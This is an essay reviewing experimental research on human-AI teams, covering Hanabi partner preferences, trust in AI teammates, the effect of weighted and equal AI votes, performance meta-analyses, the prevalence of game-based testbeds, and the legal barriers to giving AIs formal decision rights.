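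Teams with AIs developed a shared understanding in much the same way as all-human teams, and communication sped this up in both. Talking about actions and stating goals explicitly helped the mixed teams in particular. But people trusted AI teammates less than human ones, and people in mixed teams felt that their teams had less of a shared understanding.

*Who/What Is My Teammate?*, which used the same simulation, found that people's sense of shared understanding did not predict their team's performance.

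In both of these early studies, the game's design gave the AI control over its own moves. Players could resent a software teammate, but they never had to decide whether it should have that control.

### A good score with a partner nobody wants

Hanabi shows more clearly the difference between how well a team scores and how much people like their AI partner, because two players share one score and depend heavily on each other. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people each played three games with each of two AIs, without knowing which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, while Other-Play learned by reinforcement learning, which means that it played many games and adjusted its behaviour to raise the score.

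Hanabi players have to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. An AI that trains only with copies of itself can develop signals that nobody else understands. Other-Play is a training method meant to prevent this so that an AI can play with strangers, but it assumes that the strangers have prepared in the same way. Some versions of Other-Play still use a hint about colour to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a human would naturally take as information about colour.

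Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. Scores did not differ significantly, and people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, felt better understood by it, and considered it more reliable and the better player.

In the most striking cases, three people preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed, even though they scored higher with Other-Play. Each of them scored 24 out of a possible 25 in a game with Other-Play. Over three games with each AI, one person scored a total of 57 with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot, another scored 68 and 48, and the third scored 70 and 35.

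People's judgements of how well the AI was playing did not correlate significantly with the score, and their judgements of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly, at about 0.28. This is partly because a Hanabi score doesn't show how much each player contributed. A player who gives a hint about a card and then sees their partner discard it will remember the mistake, even if the game ends well.

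Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with an unpredictable partner. This would be a problem for professional teams, whose members are experts. However, the comparison included only 19 experienced players and 10 novices, and all of them rated their own experience.

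The experiment also shows that a single measure can be misleading. Players did not consistently find either AI more mentally demanding, but some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One player remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after it ignored several hints.

In the larger Hanabi study from 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, the 241 participants rated the rule-based SmartBot and the learned Other-Play about equally, and they preferred some learned AIs to rule-based ones. The study therefore doesn't support a general preference for rule-based AIs. The link between the team's score and people's preferences was again weak. The score predicted those preferences less well than technical measures such as how varied the AI's actions were and how well it played with other AIs.

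Chance can also affect which AI teammate people prefer. In *Desirable Behaviors for Companion Bots in First-Person Shooters* (2019), people played with a skilled bot and with a less skilled one programmed to be more cooperative. Overall, they had no significant preference for either. Each player tended to prefer the bot they found more helpful, and also the one they happened to see more of.

### Partners that leave people something to do

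The Hanabi studies compared AIs that differed in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, took one AI and varied how considerately it treated its partner. They had 287 people in the United States play a game in which a human and an AI try to earn a high team score. Each steers a marker around a circular arena to catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. Either player can go after any target, and targets disappear once caught.

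One version of the game had up to five targets available at a time, so the players easily got in each other's way. The other version had up to 15. Participants played with two of the five AIs in each version and chose the one they preferred.

| AI | How it behaved | Chosen with up to 5 targets | Chosen with up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Planned its best route and ignored the human's | 20% | 23% |
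| Omit | Avoided any target the human was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Did the same, and stayed in the half of the arena away from the human | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Did the same as Omit, but paused before choosing each new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Did the same as Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant AI scored more points than any other AI, but its human partners scored the fewest. When targets were scarce, its teams also had the highest score, narrowly ahead of Omit's. People still chose it in only a fifth of its pairings. In that version of the game, they chose Divide and Delay far more often, even though they considered the Ignorant AI just as competent.

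To find out what people were responding to, Mayer and colleagues used a standard model of choices between two options, X and Y:

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = U(X) − U(Y)

P is the probability of choosing an AI, and U is the AI's appeal, which the model calculates from measured features such as the AI's score. If X's appeal is 1 higher than the other AI's, the model predicts that people will choose X about 73% of the time.

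People preferred AIs whose scores were closer to their own, but neither the AI's score nor the human's had a noteworthy effect on the AI's appeal by itself. People minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked AIs that caught targets the human was already chasing.

These game statistics predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. People's questionnaire answers predicted 84% of choices with few targets and 81% with many. The higher accuracy is unsurprising because people gave those answers about the same games in the same session. Someone who has just said that one AI was more fun and felt more like a team member will probably choose it.

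Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. The results fit that conclusion, but they don't show that people want an equal. Under the rules, the human and the AI had the same right to every target. The Omit AI gave up its right whenever the human clicked on something, but the human never had to do the same. Only the Ignorant AI used its rights in full, and it was the least popular.

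Giving way to people did the team little harm, because Omit could nearly always go after something else. An AI that shares a vote has nothing else to go after, so giving way, which made AIs popular in this game, would defeat the purpose of sharing the vote.

The participants also had little reason to choose the stronger partner, because they received a flat $5 whatever the team scored. People might have tolerated the Ignorant AI if their pay or their patients' health had depended on the result.

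*Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* looked at control more directly by varying how much influence an AI had over the team's shared resources. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a decrease in its influence could encourage them to do better. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

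These effects did not consistently make people less willing to accept the AI. Acceptance depended more on whether the AI used its influence to help them achieve their personal goals. This is awkward when the AI has a vote, because team members' goals can conflict. A head of department might welcome an AI on the budget committee because it keeps voting to give her department money, and her colleagues might object to it for the same reason.

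### Do people trust an AI less than a human colleague?

Whether people treat an AI teammate as they would treat a person is a separate question.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *AI Agents as Team Members*, Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva (2023) varied whether one team member was a human or an AI, and whether that member and the rest of the team each performed well or badly. They asked about three parts of trustworthiness that researchers commonly distinguish: ability, integrity (sticking to acceptable principles) and benevolence (caring about the other person's interests).

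People rated the AI higher than the human on ability and integrity but lower on benevolence. These differences offset each other, so the two received equal ratings for trustworthiness overall.

People may therefore seem to trust an AI more than a human if most of the questions in a questionnaire are about competence, and less if most are about care and goodwill. How much each of these matters in a committee probably depends on the decision. Members who all want the right diagnosis mainly need one another to be competent. When members have competing interests, as they do over a budget, they also need to know whose interests a colleague will protect.

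Dennis and colleagues also found that people were as willing to work with the AI as with the human, but were less satisfied with the team's process when it included an AI. Good or bad performance affected people's judgments of an AI much as it affected their judgments of a human, except when they judged conflict. They perceived less conflict with an AI that performed well than with an equally good human, but about as much when either performed badly.

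People can be willing to work with an AI without accepting its vote, just as most people are willing to work with a colleague they would not want on the board.

Georganta (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, reports two experiments with less favourable results for AI. In the first, with 247 two-member teams, people trusted an AI teammate less than a human one because the AI seemed less trustworthy, not because it seemed less like them. Hedrih (2024), in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, reports that people in the second experiment, which had 106 three-member teams, considered humans and AIs similarly trustworthy.

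Team size is a plausible explanation, because someone whose only partner is an AI has nobody to check its work with, while someone in a team of three may have another person to ask. But team size varied only between the experiments, so other differences between them could also be responsible. The second experiment also had fewer than half as many teams, which made a gap harder to detect.

*Let's Think Together!* found lower trust in AIs in three-person teams, so a third member does not always close the gap. *AI-teaming*, a 2024 review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, reports that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust, coordination and communication. It also reports that trust in AI tends to decline over time because people overestimate its abilities at first. If so, an hour-long experiment may measure trust near its peak.

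Disagreements between studies are hard to resolve when they use "trust" to mean different things. *My colleague is an AI!* distinguishes four meanings: how trustworthy a teammate seems, cognitive trust (a judgement that the teammate is competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond), and trusting behaviour. A person could have high cognitive trust in an AI but no affective trust.

The questionnaires may not suit AI teammates either. Researchers designed them to measure trust in human colleagues or automated machines, and *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) warns that they may miss what is specific to mixed teams. People can sensibly say whether an autopilot is dependable or a colleague has good intentions, but it is less clear what they mean when they say that an AI has good intentions.

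*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two questionnaires, developed with data from 409 people in three studies. One measures how cooperative a partner seems, and the other how much the pair feels like a team. In one of the studies, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based AI and two with an AI trained by machine learning. This design includes the human comparison that Siu and colleagues' experiment lacked. A high score on either questionnaire wouldn't show that someone accepts an AI as an equal, because people can feel part of a team in which they expect to make the final decision.

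### How much say people would give an AI

*Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making* (Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues, 2021) examined how much weight managers thought humans and machines should have in management decisions. Managers did not want to exclude machines, but they wanted humans to have the majority. Their acceptance of an arrangement rose with the human share up to about 70%, then levelled off.

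Between one manager and one machine, this is a clear rejection of equality. But a 30% share can give an AI much more or less power depending on the decision and the number of people.

Suppose a manager's vote has a weight of 70% and an AI's has 30%. If the manager proposes a budget of $100,000 and the AI proposes $200,000, the weighted average is $130,000, so the AI influences the result. But if they have to choose between two suppliers, the manager's choice always wins.

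Now suppose several managers share the 70% equally and the option with more than half the total weight wins. The table shows how often each vote decides the outcome, out of all the ways the other members could vote on two options.

| Managers | Weight of each manager | AI's vote is pivotal | Each manager's vote is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 of 2 cases | 2 of 2 cases |
| 2 | 35% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
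| 3 | 23.3% | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 6 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

With two managers, any two members outweigh the third, so the AI has the same power as each manager. With three, the AI and one manager together hold 53.3% of the weight and can outvote the other two. The AI's vote is then pivotal three times as often as any manager's. With four managers, the AI again has the same power as each manager.

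A manager who asks for a 70–30 split may therefore be asking for an adviser, an equal or something more powerful, probably without realising it. Managers seem to want humans to prevail when they disagree with a machine. In a committee of two humans and one AI, equal votes already ensure this unless the humans disagree with each other.

Preferences about hypothetical arrangements may also change with experience. The engineering students reacted calmly to being outvoted, but this doesn't show that they accepted the voting rule, because the experiment imposed it on them and people may tolerate a rule they wouldn't choose.

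## Do teams with an AI member perform better?

People can dislike an AI teammate that helps them, as some Hanabi players did, or like one that makes their team worse. Scores are therefore a better measure of team performance than opinions, but researchers need a baseline to interpret them.

### Choosing a comparison

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and an AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer before deciding were right 69% of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

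| Comparison | Accuracy to beat | Person with AI advice (69%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 55% | 14 points better |
| Majority vote of three people | 57.5% | 11.5 points better |
| Average of the person and the AI | 64% | 5 points better |
| The AI alone | 73% | 4 points worse |

The figure for three people is a calculation that assumes independent errors. The others come from the experiment.

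A human-AI team has synergy when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The hotel-review team did not have synergy, because the AI would have done better alone. The same researchers found synergy when people classified pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%.

The comparison that matters depends on the choice someone faces. If the law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether AI advice improves on the doctor alone. A company that is free to use a person, an AI or both should ask whether the combination beats the better of the two. If it doesn't know in advance which one is better, the average of their accuracies is a reasonable standard, because that is what it could expect from picking one at random (64% on the hotel reviews).

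Beating the best member is also difficult for all-AI teams. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of language models did substantially worse than their best member, even when told which member that was. In the earlier research it cites, human teams matched their expert once they knew who the expert was.

It also matters whether the AI joins a team or takes a person's place. A team of three people might improve after adding an AI, but a fourth person might have helped just as much. If an AI replaces a person, the team might produce less than before but more per person.

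### Emergency response with one, two or three AIs

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared four kinds of three-member teams in the NeoCITIES emergency simulation, with ten teams of each kind: three people, two people and an AI, one person and two AIs, and three AIs. One member controlled the police, another the fire service and the third the hazardous-materials unit. Each sent out their own vehicles and specialists, so this was parallel control. Some emergencies needed several members, such as a tanker collision that required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck.

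The teams of three AIs scored highest. Mixed teams scored 17% lower, but about twice as high as the human-only teams.

The first AI on a team roughly doubled the average score, the second changed it by no more than 1%, and replacing the last human with an AI raised it by about a fifth. If each AI simply contributed its own skill, the gains should have been more even. The researchers suggest that people may have done better by following the AI's lead, since they could see on a map where it was sending its vehicles. One AI may have been enough to follow.

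The human-only teams were also a weak baseline. The AI had trained for over 200,000 rounds, while the 60 human participants were online workers who read a page of instructions, watched some short videos and earned $3. They played for only 25 minutes, without improving significantly. A team of experienced emergency dispatchers would be much harder to beat.

The AI could not use the team's chat, but this may have mattered little because the map showed everyone's moves. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments with simulated drone flights, all-human teams were more efficient because they coordinated better. The synthetic teammates in those experiments had trouble communicating.

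### An expert who seemed to be an AI

A skilled teammate does not always help. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality. One member moved it left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled its speed. Each saw the scene from a different position.

Ten of the teams had three people new to the task. In the other 12, two newcomers flew with "Alice", which they believed was an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter speaking through a voice changer, a setup known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. The teams with Alice passed significantly fewer rings, even though the experimenter knew the task well.

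The two kinds of team did about equally well on the largest rings and in the first of three sessions. The human-only teams did better on the smaller rings and in the later sessions. People flying with Alice moved their controls more often and talked less. Their pupils were also wider, which Qin and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher arousal. Trust in Alice rose from one session to the next, but the teams with Alice did not catch up with the human-only teams.

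Qin and colleagues conclude that having a teammate believed to be an AI made people perform worse. They partly attribute this to the AI's limited ability to adapt, which is a strange explanation because a human experimenter played the AI, Alice. The experimenter had trained to behave consistently with every team, which may have made Alice less flexible than an ordinary newcomer.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The human-only teams took part in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of team. The experimenter used an ordinary monitor while everyone else wore a headset. Of the 23 human-only teams that started, 13 dropped out or had technical problems, compared with one of the 13 teams with Alice. The human-only teams that remained may have been unusually committed.

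The scoring could also have magnified a small difference. A flight ended as soon as the team missed a ring, and the smallest, most difficult rings came last, so a team that made slightly more mistakes early on would get fewer chances at them. To isolate the effect of believing that Alice was an AI, the same expert would have to fly with every team and be introduced to half of them as a person and to the other half as an AI.

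### Designing drones and bridges

Mixed teams have also performed as well as all-human teams while using fewer people. In *Adaptation Through Communication*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024) asked teams to design a drone fleet that would make a delivery service as profitable as possible. Some teams had five people, and others had three people and two AIs, which could respond to requests or act on their own initiative. Halfway through, the researchers changed the problem in a way that the AIs' training had not covered.

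*Focus and Modality* (McComb, Boatwright and Cagan, 2023) reports that all-human and mixed teams made similar profits, both before and after the change. The mixed teams had fewer people, so their profit per person was about two thirds higher. This doesn't show that each AI did a person's work, because three people might have done nearly as well without any AIs. McComb and colleagues point out that people with the same skills can waste effort coordinating with one another. A comparison with teams of three people and no AIs would show what the AIs added.

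The people in the mixed teams had to work harder after the change. Carnegie Mellon University reports that communication in these teams nearly tripled, largely because people were talking to the AIs. Some people became "AI handlers" who kept the AIs on track. Members also felt that their teams were neither cohesive nor effective, although profits were comparable. Much of the teams' ability to adapt seems to have come from the humans, and teams with fewer humans might have struggled.

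In another drone experiment, described in Zhang, Soria Zurita and colleagues' *Data on the design and operation of drones*, every team had six people, and half the teams also had AI agents available. An experiment like this can show whether access to AI helps a team of a given size, but not whether an AI can replace a person.

Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, compared teams with and without an AI on a bridge design problem that changed abruptly partway through. The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams both before and after it.

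The AI was an adviser in this study, so the designers could ignore it. According to McComb and colleagues, it had designed bridges better than people could in earlier tests. If the better designers had copied it, they should not have done worse on the kind of problem it was good at. McComb and colleagues think these designers relied on it too much and stopped using their own insight. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* also mentions mental overload and misplaced confidence. Overload and over-reliance sound like opposite problems, but they could have affected different designers, or the same designers at different times.

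The bridge result also shows that an average can hide differences between teams. If an AI improves the performance of weak teams by as much as it reduces that of strong ones, the average stays the same, but an organisation that employs mostly strong designers would perform worse with it.

### Advertising teams tested in the field

The AIs in these design studies had narrow skills, whereas a language model can write, discuss and edit almost as a colleague would. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested a language model with 2,234 people, who made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 people to work with an AI and the other 976 to work with another person.

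Each pair shared a screen and had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as possible, with $100 prizes for quantity and quality. Both partners could chat, write and edit the text, and choose or generate pictures. The AI, which used GPT-4o, received an up-to-date view of the work and decided every ten seconds whether to act. Ju and Aral did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, but 94.5% of those working with the AI recognised that it was one.

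The partners had equal control over the draft, but not over the final decision. In a human pair, both people had to confirm each ad before submitting it, so either could block it. The AI couldn't submit an ad or stop its partner from submitting one.

Human pairs submitted an average of 7.6 ads and human-AI pairs submitted 5.8, so replacing a person with an AI reduced the team's output by 24%. But a human pair takes up two people's time, and people with an AI partner produced about 50% more ads per person. Human-AI pairs would therefore suit an agency that is short of staff, but not one that needs as many ads as possible from each pair.

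The confirmation rule may explain part of the gain per person, because two people who must agree on every ad will take longer than one person who can decide alone, even if the AI contributes nothing. The experiment also had no participants working alone. If a person working alone could submit 5.8 ads in 40 minutes, the AI added nothing to the count. Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive. Without results for a person alone and the AI alone, the experiment cannot test for synergy.

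A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads by human-AI pairs scored 0.32 points higher for their text and 0.14 points lower for their images. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind. The human-AI ads were also more similar to each other, which could be a drawback for an agency that wants a range of ideas.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X for 20 days. Users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. The two kinds of ad did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The estimated click rate was about 1% lower for the human-AI ads, with a margin of error from roughly 6% lower to 4% higher, so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

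Ju and Aral argue that working with AI had a benefit that this overall result doesn't show. Ads with better text got more clicks, and they estimate that the human-AI pairs' better text raised the click rate of those pairs' ads by about 1%. This estimate is less reliable than the overall comparison because text quality was not randomly assigned, so ads with good text may have had other strengths that brought in the clicks.

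In human-AI pairs, people who sent a larger share of messages about the task made better-rated ads, and people who chatted more socially made worse-rated ones. In human pairs, more social conversation was associated with higher output. These are correlations too, and people who were better at making ads may have talked more about the work.

The authors have a commercial interest in this kind of research. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), a later study on the same platform, discloses that they cofounded a company that distributes the platform and sells AI personalisation services. The field test's result would not obviously help to sell AI teammates, which is some reassurance.

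Larger teams may need more organisation to benefit from an AI. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, ran 1,482 sessions of data-analysis tasks in which AI agents worked with simulated humans. Adding collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating its work. Performance improved when members shared a memory and certain actions needed approval from a designated member, most clearly in teams of three. The approval rule gave one member a veto the others lacked, so part of the improvement came with less equal decision rights. Simulated humans cannot feel ignored or defer out of politeness, so real teams might respond differently.

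### Results from 106 experiments

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the performance of humans alone, an AI alone and the two together.

To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

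g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the better of the two working alone did better still. The effect size, g, is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores vary. Human-AI combinations had a g of +0.64 compared with humans alone, and −0.23 compared with whichever of the human and the AI did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination beat about 74% of the humans working alone, but only about 41% of the scores in the second comparison.

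The average covers very different results.

| Experiments | g against the better of human and AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human when alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it, which would fit the bird and hotel-review results. If they are right, synergy should become rarer as AIs overtake people at more tasks, unless people find other ways to contribute.

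The gain on creative tasks is uncertain because it rests on only 34 comparisons and was not significantly different from zero, although it was significantly better than the result for decisions. The standard a creative team has to beat has also risen since 2023. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that teams of language models did substantially better than human teams across six practical creative tasks. The best AI idea scored 58% higher than the best human one. A mixed team could now do much better than a human team and still do worse than the AIs alone.

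The test for synergy is also slightly too strict. It compares the combination with whichever partner had the higher measured average, and the higher average is more likely to have been raised by chance. Some combinations that appear to fall just short of the better partner may have matched it.

### Feedback and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, argue that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn how to use this information. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the studies had any conditions in which participants saw the right answer after each case.

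People who never learn the right answers can't find out whether convincing explanations tend to come with correct ones. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, teams did worse on average than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both, teams did better (g = +0.30). Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that feedback went with better results in studies with explanations. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

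The idea that feedback helps human-AI teams is promising but has little evidence so far. The positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to +0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results because they used easier tasks or better AIs. However, the pattern remained when Berger and colleagues accounted for the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded.

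### Why these averages cannot settle what equal votes do

In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a human received the AI's input and made the final decision, so both the original analysis and the reanalysis mainly measure how well people use advice. If the AI had an equal vote, the human would no longer have the final say when the two disagreed.

In the hotel review task, one person advised by the AI was right 69% of the time. If two people who are each right 55% of the time voted with the same AI, the majority would be right about 66% of the time, assuming all their errors were independent. One person voting with two such AIs would be right 75% of the time if the AIs' errors were independent, and 73% if the AIs always agreed.

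Feedback might also help a voting team less than it helps a person with an adviser, because two bad AIs can still outvote someone who has learned not to trust them.

The team experiments did not test whether people and AIs who all vote freely do better together than either would alone. The emergency and spacecraft teams had parallel control, and the advertising teams shared a draft that only the human could submit. Hu and colleagues gave AIs binding votes but controlled how those AIs voted.

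## Why does most of the evidence come from game-like settings?

In almost every study that gave an AI a vote or control on the same terms as people, the participants played a game or worked through a simulation. They played Hanabi, chased moving targets, sent fire engines to simulated fires and designed hypothetical bridges. The essay committees are the main exception, but even their rankings did not affect the children who wrote the essays.

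It is less clear whether games and simulations also dominate research on human-AI teams in general, most of which has little to do with equal decision rights.

### How much of the research uses games

In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025 and classified only 20 of them (19%) as gaming and entertainment. Another 22% dealt with teamwork in general, while aviation and defence, emergency response and healthcare together made up 32%.

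But a study's field is different from its setting, and Kargarnovin and colleagues recorded only the field. Researchers who want to help air forces may still test students on a computer game. The healthcare group includes an experiment on a platform called CAJA, which *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) lists as an experimental game about spotting defective boxes. According to Kargarnovin and colleagues' descriptions, at least two of the other eight healthcare studies and at least four of the 11 emergency-response studies also used a game or simulation. Adding these seven studies to the 20 gaming studies raises the share to 26%. The true figure is probably much higher, because many of the descriptions don't mention the setting.

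Of the 54 studies Hughes and Habli analysed, only ten were meant to produce findings about gaming, but 17 used commercial games, such as the cooking game Overcooked and the car-football game Rocket League. Another six used games or platforms that researchers had built. Most of the rest (29) were other experiments and simulations, on tasks ranging from labelling images to handling an aircraft emergency. Only two took place in an ordinary educational setting, such as a university course. So about 43% of the studies used a game or a purpose-built platform, and in nearly all the others a bad decision would probably have hurt nobody.

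None of these researchers counted studies with equal decision rights. Hughes and Habli came closest by recording who managed and who advised. AIs advised in 32 studies and managed in two, while humans managed in 20 and advised in four. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in 103 testbeds, the simulated tasks researchers use to study teams. Humans led in most, and only two let either a human or an AI lead.

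Team size is another obstacle. Just over half of the 103 testbeds, and 34 of Hughes and Habli's 54 studies, had one human and one AI. Two members with equal votes can only agree or tie, so most of this research could not have tested majority voting.

Kargarnovin and colleagues also report a shift since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied work with higher stakes. Their evidence is a map of keywords, coloured by the average year of the papers that used them. Words such as "trust" and "healthcare" tend to appear in newer papers. This shows that researchers' interests have changed, but it is weak evidence that experiments have moved out of the laboratory, because a study of a simulated hospital ward can also have the keyword "healthcare".

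### What a game offers researchers

Many games come close to what a good testbed for human-AI teams needs. Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) used surveys of military experts and researchers to identify these needs in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. The task should be easy to learn but hard to master, with adjustable difficulty and time pressure. A human or an AI should be able to fill any role, and the software should record what everyone does.

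Games also have scores, so researchers can tell whether a team did well. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a study of signs of trust in brain activity, two students and an AI placed pins on a map of Denver to decide where to send crime-prevention resources. Their goal was to "catch" as many crimes as possible, which the software could count, whereas a real police department never finds out how many crimes a different plan would have prevented.

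A game can also produce many decisions in a short time. The students in the bridge experiment voted in 30 rounds. A committee that votes once a month would need two and a half years to make as many decisions, and both its members and its AI might change in the meantime. Asiala and colleagues recommend games with short rounds that people can learn quickly. Beginners' mistakes make it hard to detect the effect of whatever the researchers are varying.

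In a game, researchers can also decide how good the AI is, whereas a hospital would not let them install one that missed tumours on purpose. In *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours*, participants defended cities from falling missiles with an AI that helped them aim. The study varied how reliable the AI was and, separately, whether its errors followed a pattern or were random. It also included rounds with a perfect AI and rounds with none. This design lets researchers tell whether people dislike an AI for making mistakes or for making unpredictable ones.

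Some researchers go further and simulate the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, found simulated AI in seven studies, about a third of those it covered.

Games suit studies of equal decision rights mainly because an AI can easily take part in them. It only has to make a move that the software recognises, whereas the AI in the essay committees needed a hidden person to follow the conversation. In the Denver task, the students and the AI could each place, move or delete pins, including their teammates' pins. This is an unusually complete form of parallel control, since each member could undo the others' changes.

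A simulation also lets researchers vary how much authority the AI has. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, each participant worked with four AIs to identify targets under each of four arrangements. The AIs left identification to the human, suggested an answer, marked a target for the human to approve, or marked it and let the mark stand unless the human changed it. The human could reverse the AIs' decisions even in the last arrangement, so none gave the AIs an equal say, but the simulation could have included one that did. It would be much harder to change a surgeon's authority over an AI several times in one study.

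The commercial game Overcooked! 2 is less convenient because it doesn't connect to AI systems, so one research group had hidden people play the AI's part. Several others wrote their own versions, in which players make onion soup, salad, sushi or apple juice. When Asiala and colleagues asked for advice on building a new testbed, several people told them to look for an existing one instead. Reusing a testbed saves money and makes results easier to compare, but it also means that games can remain popular simply because the software already exists.

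Students and online workers also cost little to recruit. The Denver study paid students $15 an hour plus a bonus. For *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) paid 200 online workers $2 each for a task of about seven minutes, or $400 in total before fees. A day with 20 doctors would cost far more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that online workers doing low-stakes tasks may not represent real situations.

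Finally, game-like tasks let researchers disrupt a team's work without endangering anyone. In *A Distributed Teaming Testbed for Human-Machine Collaboration in Futuristic Space Missions*, Zahmat Doost, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly teams recovered from disruptions, which would be reckless to cause on a real space mission.

Old records, such as the dermatologists' judgements that Berger and colleagues reused, are another safe source of evidence. They can show how accurate a committee might be, but not how its members would react to losing a vote.

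### Why organisations rarely allow an equal vote

Legal rules also make equal votes difficult to study at work. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be human. Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the same of management board members. British law lets one company serve as a director of another if at least one director is human, but an AI is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot be a director.

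Directors could still agree to follow a majority that includes an AI. However, Britain's Companies Act requires each director to exercise independent judgement, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to obey a vote. The decision would also legally be the directors' own. An AI's vote could therefore be decisive even though the AI would legally be only an adviser. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund is a rare case of an AI with a formal vote.

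Outside the boardroom, the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee "high-risk" AI systems and be able to disregard, override or reverse their output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's credit and evaluating students' work, so an AI on an essay committee could well fall under the rule.

The Act doesn't specify whether an AI may have a vote. But if two AIs could outvote the person who oversees them, that person would need a veto to override the result, and the votes would then no longer be equal. A committee of two people and one AI is harder to judge, because the two people can overrule the AI together but neither can do so alone. The organisation might satisfy the rule by letting someone outside the committee override its decisions, which would keep the members' votes equal but mean that the committee's decisions were not final.

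These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and grading, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The oversight duty therefore cannot be the main reason past studies used games, though it may discourage organisations from trying equal votes now.

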